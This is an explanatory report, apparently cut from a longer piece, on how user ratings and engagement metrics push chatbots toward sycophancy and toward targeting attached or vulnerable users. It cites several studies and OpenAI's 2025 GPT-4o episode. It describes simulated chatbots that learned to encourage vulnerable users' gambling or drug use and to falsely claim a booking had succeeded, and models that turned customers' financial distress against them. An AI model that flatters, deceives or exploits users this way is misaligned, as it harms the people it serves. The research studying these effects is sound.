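Users can also get agreement by insisting on it. Anthropic's 2026 study found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all conversations about personal guidance.

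Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's written principles. In tests on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, though other changes between the two models may have contributed. The training suggests that a company can learn from what users ask for without making their approval the goal.

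### Whether attached users talk to chatbots more

The best evidence on attachment and volume of use comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers used automated classifiers to analyze more than 3 million conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They defined heavy users as those who ranked among the mode's top 1,000 users by number of messages on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of the mode's users.

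The classifiers tested for 25 signs of emotional engagement, such as users seeking support or ChatGPT calling them pet names. Every sign was more common among heavy users, and pet names were more than twice as common.

The researchers then examined about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. For most of the signs, most users showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. The signs appeared regularly only among the tenth of users who showed them most, a few of whom showed them in more than half of their conversations.

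The researchers chose that tenth by ranking people separately for each sign, according to the share of their conversations in which it appeared, not by how much they used ChatGPT. Everyone ranked was already a heavy user, so the result shows that a small minority of heavy users have most of the emotional conversations. It doesn't show whether that minority sends more messages than other heavy users.

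Heavy voice users are also unusual among heavy users. In a preliminary sample of about 399,000 conversations, most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. A study of people who use ChatGPT heavily for programming would probably have found far less emotion.

In the survey, heavy voice users were only slightly more likely than the comparison group to consider ChatGPT a friend and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed. Most people in both groups did not consider it a friend. The survey was voluntary and appeared on ChatGPT's website, although the voice mode was initially available only on phones. But among about 400 heavy users for whom the researchers had both survey answers and conversation data, those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more affection and sought more support in their conversations.

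### Whether heavy use causes dependence

The same collaboration ran a four-week trial with 981 people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

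People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialized less at the end of the trial, after accounting for their earlier scores. They also reported more problematic use, such as compulsive use that disrupted their lives. Among the tenths of participants who spent the most time with it, dependence and problematic use rose significantly over the month, while socializing fell.

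Most participants were not very dependent. Their average score after the first week was 1.45 on a five-point scale that measured distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. They spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

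The trial also can't establish that heavy use causes dependence, because the researchers assigned voices and topics but let people choose how long to talk. Heavy use may make people dependent, but becoming dependent may also lead people to use ChatGPT more, and a bereavement or breakup could increase both. Dependence scores from the first week strongly predicted scores at the end, and people who had used companion chatbots before the trial finished it more dependent than others. Some of the differences therefore probably began before the heavy use that the researchers recorded. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out that holidays or the season explained the average changes in loneliness and socializing.

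The random assignments offer some clues, but they are hard to interpret. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for about 42% longer each day than people assigned text, yet they were less dependent on it after the researchers adjusted for time. That adjustment can mislead because the voice affected how long people used ChatGPT. Someone who chooses to type for ten minutes a day may be more devoted to ChatGPT than someone who talks for ten minutes because the voice is pleasant.

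After the same adjustment, people assigned personal topics became less dependent than those who chose their own. Among people who talked for longer, those with impersonal topics were more dependent than those who chose their own. A company that looks only for emotional conversations could therefore miss some dependent users.

OpenAI and MIT's data on heavy voice users show little evidence that dependence grows steadily with use. The researchers followed these users for up to three months and measured trends for those active on at least 14 days. Signs of emotional engagement mostly stayed level or declined, but increased in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in users' lives caused the increase.

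The reason dependent people talk to chatbots more doesn't affect a count of today's ratings, but it matters for the next model. If heavy use creates dependence, training a chatbot to keep people talking could increase the number of dependent users, whose feedback was already a concern.

### A year on Character.AI

A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed existing users of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play fictional characters, friends or partners. It surveyed 1,182 users in the United States and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Of these, 331 still used chatbots. About 52% of those 331 described their relationship with chatbots as involving companionship at the start, and 66% did a year later. Companionship is evidently far more common among established users of this app than among users of Claude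 or ChatGPT.

People whose daily lives involved chatbots more at the start of the study used them more for companionship a year later, with a standardized coefficient of 0.32. People who first came mainly for companionship later used chatbots more intensively, with a coefficient of 0.40. Both associations held after accounting for earlier levels of companionship and intensity, so they are better evidence of a link over time than a single survey would be. But people reported for themselves how much chatbots featured in their lives, and their messages were not counted.

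People whose initial use was one standard deviation more intense had nearly twice the odds of still using chatbots a year later, while those who came for companionship had about the same odds as everyone else. Companion users may therefore contribute more feedback while they remain, but not necessarily for longer.

People who remained more engaged with chatbots reported slightly lower well-being. Through this continued engagement, initial use that was one standard deviation more intense predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The lower well-being was mainly associated with spending less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time, current chatbot use and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so some people may have turned to chatbots because they were already isolated or unhappy.

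The study also lost many of the people whose experience matters most here, because those who used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to complete the second survey. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for differences they could measure, but they could not know what had happened to the people who dropped out.

### What Claude users approved of

Heavy use increases attached users' influence on the model only if they also rate answers. *Who's in Charge?* is the closest study of what people approve of in conversations that could harm them. It examines conversations for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's neighbors are part of a conspiracy, declare a partner abusive after hearing only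 one side, or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged.

The study measures potential because researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what happened next or what the person truly values. Claude models rated this potential from none to severe in each relevant conversation in the sample of 1.5 million. The most common severe form was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300.

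Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations that showed more attachment. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, attachment was also one of the factors most strongly associated with signs that actual harm followed. But the same models scored both attachment and disempowerment from the same text, so a user who tells Claude that it understands them better than anyone else may score higher on both.

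The researchers compared the share of positive ratings across different kinds of conversation, using more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. People rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential positively more often than average. This was true of all three forms of disempowerment potential and consistent across subjects.

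Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs as a result of the conversation, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was well below average when users appeared to have made judgments or taken actions that went against their values. The lower approval is partly a product of the method, because the researchers recognized many of these cases by the users' regret, and someone who tells Claude that they should have trusted their own intuition is likely to choose thumbs-down. Critics of momentary approval would still expect this contrast, because users disliked the outcome only once they could see it.

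Each person saw only the answer Claude gave, so the comparison does not show that people preferred a disempowering answer to a better one. Some of the conversations with average approval may have scored lower because Claude made an obvious mistake. Above-average approval is also not evidence about attached users in particular, because most ordinary participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues also chose the affirming chatbot.

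The largest gap in the evidence for the steering argument is that the researchers could not group these ratings by user, because they analyzed conversations one at a time to protect privacy. The published comparison also breaks down approval by disempowerment potential, not by attachment. Attachment and approval both correlate with disempowerment potential, but that doesn't mean attached users approve more often. The extra approval could come entirely from unattached people who wanted to hear that they were right.

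Disempowerment potential and signs of vulnerability both became more common in the rated conversations during the study, especially from about June 2025. The researchers suggest that people may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or that more of the raters were vulnerable. Emotional conversations may also have become a larger share of the feedback because, as models improved, people had fewer ordinary errors to complain about.

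Vulnerable users' share of ratings could grow substantially even if they did nothing differently. In a hypothetical case where they give 50 of every 1,000 ratings, and better answers halve the number of ratings everyone else gives, their share would rise from 5% to about 9.5%. Under pooled weighting, their influence would nearly double.

### Whether a preference model made the same choices

Above-average approval would matter less if the rest of training corrected for it. The researchers therefore tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

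The researchers first had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might tempt a chatbot into a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, picking the reply that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets, and had another model judge whether that reply was disempowering.

For comparison, they included one artificial preference model that always avoided disempowering replies and another that always chose them. The expected results are easy to calculate. If a fraction d of the replies are disempowering and the researchers choose from N replies, the chance that the winner is disempowering is:

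always avoids them: d^N

ignores the difference: d

always chooses them: 1 − (1 − d)^N

When d is 50% and N is 8, these chances are about 0.4%, 50% and 99.6%. If the preference model had a weaker but consistent leaning, the chance would still move steadily away from 50% as N increased.

When the standard preference model chose its favorite from a larger set of replies, the rate of disempowering replies did not substantially rise or fall. The model therefore did not reproduce the leaning toward such replies in users' ratings, but it did not correct the problem either. Optimizing for it would have left any existing inclination in Claude to give disempowering replies roughly unchanged.

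The 360 conversations were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how often the preference model would make such choices in everyday use. The model that judged the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. The test also covered a model trained to be honest and harmless as well as helpful, and a model trained only on thumbs ratings might behave differently.

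### From attachment to a share of the ratings

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users are emotionally attached suggests that they would find it hard to outvote everyone else. In the goodnight example, the clingy reply won only if attached users gave more than 20% of the ratings. The example assumed that 2% of users were attached, so each had to give about 12 times as many ratings as any other user. At 0.15%, each would have to give about 166 times as many. A broader definition of attachment would include more users and lower that multiple.

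On a companion app, attached users may pass the 20% threshold without rating more often than other people. If half of the Character.AI users who described companionship at the start of Zhang and colleagues' study were attached, they would be about 26% of those who kept using chatbots. The danger of a minority outvoting the majority therefore depends heavily on the product.

We don't know how often attached users of general assistants rate responses. They seem to talk to chatbots more than others do, but frequent use is only weakly linked to having ever clicked a rating button. Anthropic has most of what it needs to estimate this. It could run its attachment classifier on a random sample of rated conversations and a random sample of all conversations from the same months. If attachment appeared in 0.3% of all conversations but 0.6% of rated ones, those conversations would be about twice as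 likely as others to be rated.

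## What training does with a vulnerable minority's ratings

The 20% threshold applies only if the chatbot says goodnight to everyone in the same way. If conversations contain signs of which users are attached, training can teach the model one reply for them and another for everyone else, so neither group's ratings have to outweigh the other's.

One group's ratings can therefore have two effects. Spill-over changes how the model treats everyone. It happens when the model can't distinguish the groups and learns a single compromise, weighted by how many ratings each group gives. In targeting, the model learns to behave differently toward users who show signs of belonging to the group. Those signs may come from the user's messages, a stored memory of earlier chats or a profile.

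Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when it can't see who is rating. They proved that, with unlimited ratings of randomly chosen pairs, the usual Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of reply a = average over all replies b of P(a preferred to b)

P is the share of ratings that favor a over b, regardless of who gave them. In one example, a college-admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students. Most of its users are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count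 as favoring options that are widely acceptable over those with deep support. Stronger preferences can't help a minority win under this rule, but under pooled weighting it can win by submitting more ratings.

### Why targeting earns more reward

Suppose a chatbot can give either an indulgent or a frank reply to someone tempted to gamble again. Vulnerable users approve of the indulgent reply 90% of the time and the frank one 40%. Other users approve of the indulgent reply 40% of the time and the frank one 70%. The table shows the average approval that three ways of behaving would get.

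| The chatbot's behavior | Vulnerable users give 2% of ratings | Vulnerable users give 45% of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 69.4% | 56.5% |
| Indulgent with everyone | 41.0% | 62.5% |
| Indulgent only with vulnerable users | 70.4% | 79.0% |

If the chatbot must treat everyone alike, indulgence wins only when vulnerable users give more than 37.5% of the ratings. Indulging only those users wins at any share, and its advantage over being frank with everyone is their share of the ratings multiplied by 50 percentage points.

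Even a gain of one point can matter, because training can change the replies to vulnerable users without losing any approval from the others. The idealized training described earlier multiplies the odds of a reply by exp(gap / β), and the gap can differ from prompt to prompt. For a prompt that clearly comes from a vulnerable user, the gap here is 0.5, however small the group is. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the indulgent reply by about 148. A small group gives the model fewer examples, so real training may take longer to produce the full increase or stop before it does.

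The result also depends on the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training has little to amplify if the model almost never gives a certain kind of reply. If the indulgent reply starts with a one-in-10,000 chance, multiplying its odds by 148 makes it only about 1.5% likely. But a second round of the same process, starting from the new model, would raise that to about 69%.

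Signs of vulnerability are usually ambiguous. In this example, indulging a user earns better ratings on average whenever the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 37.5%. If vulnerable users give 2% of the ratings, a sign has to be about 29 times as common in their conversations as in other people's to raise the chance above that threshold. If they give 20%, it has to be only 2.4 times as common. As the group's share of ratings grows, the model therefore needs less evidence before it indulges someone, and it indulges more people outside the group by mistake. If the group gives more than 37.5% of the ratings, the model needs no sign at all and indulges everyone it cannot clearly rule out as vulnerable.

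### A simulated therapist

In the simulation mentioned earlier, from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would produce targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters and some safety training, and used language models to play users who rated conversations from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both, had the new version hold more conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

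In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and the chatbot learned to tell users that it had made the booking. In the therapy setting, users described problems such as gambling, smoking or theft and were tempted to give in. At first, every simulated user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds. For example, when a pharmacist considered selling medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets, the chatbot called her plan clever.

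The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Each conversation began with notes that the chatbot had supposedly kept from earlier sessions. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behavior by those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

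The researchers also tested a version trained with 10% vulnerable users. In one conversation, a fictional restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine, asked about taking a small dose to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the therapist's guidance, the chatbot told him that he needed the drug. The researchers then changed only his character traits, making him willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, and the chatbot challenged his belief that he needed it.

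The chatbot learned the harmful behavior even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In further tests, half of the users were vulnerable, and in one of these tests the only clue to which ones was their favorite color, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful.

In another test, vulnerable users and other users opened with the same messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and, because it misidentified some of the other users, in 20% of conversations with them. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common vulnerable users are, which fits the calculation above.

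User feedback makes targeting easier than paid annotation does. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general. A user, by contrast, has often told the chatbot a lot about themselves before rating its answer.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Training on exploitable feedback often left scores for sycophancy and toxic language unchanged, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The sycophancy tests use items such as a quiz question with the user's guess attached, which don't indicate that the user depends on the chatbot.

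Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the test scores. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The simulation shows that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeting without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful advice, and the notes described these users' characters far more clearly than most real conversations would. A real person who depends on a chatbot might still give it a thumbs-down for encouraging drug use.

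Model size is a smaller concern than it first appears, because harmful behavior also increased substantially when Williams and colleagues trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The 2% result, however, comes from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The method may also have given vulnerable users more influence than their 2% share of users, because the chatbot learned only from the most extreme ratings. If the researchers ranked all conversations together and every vulnerable user's conversation landed in the top sixteenth, that 2% would supply 32% of the positive examples. Real thumbs ratings could also give a group more influence than its share of users if people mostly rate answers that delight or annoy them.

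### What happens when users' wishes are hidden

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the main follow-up, compared spill-over and targeting in one experiment. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to comfort simulated users, with the users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied this group's share from zero to 50%.

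They then tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A model's reply counted as an endorsement if it cleared the poster without naming any fault.

When the model had no information during training about what users wanted, it became more lenient with everyone. The original model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters, and training without any validation seekers left that figure about the same. For every 10 percentage points added to the validation seekers' share, the figure rose by 3.1 points according to one automated judge and 4.4 according to another.

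A model could become more lenient because it no longer recognizes who is at fault, or because it still does but excuses more people anyway. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with two measures from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of not-at-fault posters the model endorses, and F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the model treats the two groups more differently, and a lower c means it endorses people more readily.

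The original model endorsed 61% of posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. The researchers estimated that raising the validation seekers' share from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Those changes would raise the original model's endorsement rates to about 79% and 50%. It would still distinguish the two groups at least as well as before, but it would endorse many more posters in both.

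Asking the model to say directly if the poster was in the wrong gave users no measurable protection. In models trained with about 25% or 50% validation seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when posts included this request and 13 points when they didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The result changed when the model had access to each user's goal during training. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. But it endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model did. There was still a little spill-over, with at-fault posters who asked for honesty about 3 points more likely to get an endorsement.

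These results support the idea that the effect of a group's ratings depends on whether the model can recognize the group. They don't show how clear the signs must be. In one run, Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated goal with an arbitrary tag, and the model did not learn to target, whereas the model that Williams and colleagues trained with favorite colors did. But the model in Zhang and colleagues' run also settled into a different way of earning reward, so the run is weak evidence that arbitrary signs don't work.

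Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy again barely detected the change. The researchers also checked publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than the starting models did. The trained models differed from their starting models in several ways, so their users' wishes may not have caused the increase.

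If the experiment's trend held at every share of the feedback, validation seekers who gave 2% of it would raise endorsement of at-fault posters by less than one point. If the same people were overrepresented and gave 45%, as in the earlier goodnight example, they would raise it by 14 to 20 points. These are rough estimates based on simulated users, and the lower one extends the trend below 12%, the smallest share tested.

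### Larger models and real users

Research with real users is less conclusive because it doesn't separate the two effects as cleanly. The closest test is Meta's experiment with Love reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Users gave these reactions to only about 0.1% of messages, and they clustered in areas such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The developers raised the share of loved messages in the reward model's training data to 10%, so each one counted about 100 times as much as an ordinary message.

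The most visible change in the resulting chatbot was a more positive, bubbly tone. This tone could have spread from the kinds of conversation that attract Love reactions. However, the reward model received up to ten turns of each conversation, so it might have learned that affection is welcome in some contexts and not in others. The clustering is also by topic, so it doesn't show whether attached users gave most of the reactions.

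Shapira and colleagues show that, when training pressure is weak, pooled ratings make a model more or less agreeable depending on whether agreement earns more or less reward on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 23.4 points where users had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

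The gap nearly vanished in a dataset of judgments from annotators in five countries, and it was −2.3 points on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. A company that mixes users' votes with more deliberate judgments may therefore avoid some of the spillover. But Chatbot Arena's voters were comparing models and may not resemble people who confide in a companion chatbot.

Other studies examine how trained models respond to personal information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored memory profiles were also associated with more agreement, though not in every model. Memory could therefore give a model the signs it needs to target vulnerable users.

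Most of this extra agreement, however, seems to be a general response to personal information, whoever it describes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a conversation from a different persona could also make models agree more. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.5% of the sycophantic cases were specific to particular profiles, defined as cases where at most a quarter of the profiles triggered sycophancy on the same question. None of these tests can show whether users' ratings caused the extra agreement.

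Recent models can also exploit signs of vulnerability when given an incentive. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models secret sales goals. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

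Of the 15 models, 12 used customers' distress or money troubles in this way. The nine open models exploited customers who said money was tight 10.4 points more often than those who said it wasn't. Having nobody to talk to made no measurable difference, which is somewhat reassuring about lonely users. One of the newest models, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The incentive in this study came from written instructions, so the study shows that many models can use a person's vulnerability against them, but not that training on ratings makes them do so.

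### Harm without a large share of the ratings

If the model can't recognize attached users, they can change its behavior noticeably only if they give a substantial share of the feedback. Spill-over therefore depends largely on whether they are overrepresented in that feedback. If they make up 0.15% of users, as OpenAI estimates, and rate as often as everyone else, the slope Zhang and colleagues measured would imply a rise of less than a tenth of a point.

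A model can learn to target vulnerable users even if they aren't overrepresented in the ratings. The number of examples matters more than the group's share, and even 0.15% of ChatGPT's users could supply many. It is unknown whether training would pick out such a small group, because the vulnerable group in Williams and colleagues' simulation was 2% of users, a share about 13 times as large. Extra ratings from heavy users could speed up the learning or make the model act on weaker signs of vulnerability. But limiting each user's ratings would not remove the incentive to target, because treating vulnerable users differently from others would still earn more approval.

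The company would get little warning from average ratings. In the two-group example, targeting receives the highest approval of the three behaviors because each group gets the reply it likes, so a company that looked only at satisfaction would see an improvement.

The people harmed may not have rated anything. A recently widowed person might tell a chatbot that they have nobody else to talk to. If earlier users who wrote similar things gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to rely on the chatbot, that person could get the same kind of reply in their first conversation.

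## What happened when ChatGPT followed its users' reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had helped shape through ratings and had liked in tests. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less warm model, but a day of public complaints from users forced it to promise to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers.

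### The update of April 2025

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this was widespread.

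Testing each change separately could miss such a problem. Suppose the primary reward signal scores a frank reply 10 points higher than a flattering one. The new thumbs signal shifts the scores 6 points toward the flattering reply, and another change shifts them 5 points the same way. The frank reply still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply comes out one point ahead and training starts to make such replies more common.

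Before the release, the model mostly did well on OpenAI's standard tests of its skills and behavior, and the small number of users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test in the release process measured. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because users seemed to like it.

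The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not yet describe in detail how the answers differed.

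### Who supplied the ratings

OpenAI has never disclosed which users supplied the thumbs ratings, how many each person gave, or whether it limited anyone's influence. The same reward signal could have come from millions of people who each slightly favored agreeable answers, or from a small group who favored them strongly and rated far more often. The April update is therefore good evidence that user feedback can favor flattery, but it doesn't show that heavy users were responsible.

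OpenAI's explanations concern other kinds of weighting. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the company published soon after the withdrawal, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that OpenAI's teams had found a similar cause, which was that they had given too much weight in training to conversations that users liked. OpenAI could correct that by giving all thumbs ratings less weight while still using pooled weighting.

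The A/B tests suggest that the flattery appealed to users beyond a few prolific raters. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that testers preferred answers from the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. However, OpenAI has not published the size of either effect, how it chose the testers or how long the test lasted. The length matters because, as the earlier website example showed, short tests include too many frequent visitors even when each participant counts equally.

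After the release, OpenAI's most vocal users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Some of these critics were probably heavy users, and they helped expose a fault that the ratings had rewarded. Evidently, not everyone who cares enough to complain in public wants a more affectionate chatbot.

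Withdrawing HH did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries include GG among the updates that Altman, the company's chief executive, called too "sycophant-y and annoying". If OpenAI first used thumbs ratings as a reward signal in HH, that signal cannot explain the flattery in GG. But OpenAI also said thumbs ratings were part of how it normally taught its models, so it may have used them to train GG in another way.

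As one remedy, OpenAI planned to let some users volunteer to test models before release and give direct feedback, which could give enthusiasts more influence. Volunteers are likely to be more invested in ChatGPT than a random sample of users, although they may also notice faults sooner. OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

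### Return visits

The return rates described earlier had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success by the April update. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial among staff used to judging research by its technical achievements.

The evidence that return visits helped HH win comes from the unnamed employees. In its account of the release, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the A/B test results it examines, but doesn't specify which ones mattered in this decision. The company's spokesperson told the reporters that return visits show ChatGPT is useful.

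A small group of attached users would have limited power over this measure, especially if they already visited most days. If a group makes up a fraction n of users and returns on a fraction r of days, the most it can add to the average daily return rate is:

maximum increase = n(1 − r)

Suppose 2% of users are attached and already return on 80% of days. Even if a new model brought all of them back every day, the overall return rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. A company that wants a larger increase has to get less frequent users to return more often. Optimizing for return visits could therefore turn occasional users into daily ones, some of whom might become attached, even if existing heavy users had little influence on the optimization.

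OpenAI continued to pursue daily use after the April update. In October 2025, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all staff. He warned of intense competition and wrote that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo with the announcement set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's internal messages described the announcement to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also wanted to make "better use of user signals". Futurism expected this to make the models more sycophantic, but the phrase could equally mean filtering or balancing the signals.

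### The protest over GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the menu that had let people choose GPT-4o. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two main kinds of loss. Some people had built their work around the old models or suspected that OpenAI was now sending their questions to cheaper ones. Others missed the personality of a model they had used. In one post, which received 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

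Ten thousand upvotes is about one for every 70,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users at the time. It is also unclear how many upvoters shared the author's attachment, because the same post accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch, and readers could have upvoted it for that alone.

On August 8, Altman wrote in a post, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. The company would watch how much people used the older models when deciding how long to offer them. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* reports that Altman also admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. Within about a week of the launch, the company put GPT-4o back in the standard menu for all paying customers and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal,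 according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

The protesters may have succeeded partly because some of them were paying customers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes users who said they had canceled their subscriptions, though it is unclear how many did. Public protest also gave more influence to people who could attract attention. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so free users who had grown attached to it did not get it back.

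When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said it had earlier restored the model because of feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who wanted more time to move their creative work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company wrote that this feedback also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

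This is the clearest documented case of a minority changing ChatGPT for other people without using a rating button. The warmth controls let users choose for themselves, but changes to the model's personality reached people who had never asked for them. It is uncertain how much of the influence came from attached users. At least 30% of the first-week complaints that Dai and colleagues studied involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. The rest could have come from people who wanted a familiar tool or disliked losing a choice.

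OpenAI also had its own reasons to make the new models warmer. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that the backlash over the colder personality forced the company to restore GPT-4o, which fits how quickly it reversed course. But by October the company was worried about competition and daily use among its whole audience, and it might have made later models warmer even if the most attached users had kept quiet.

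### How GPT-4o was retired

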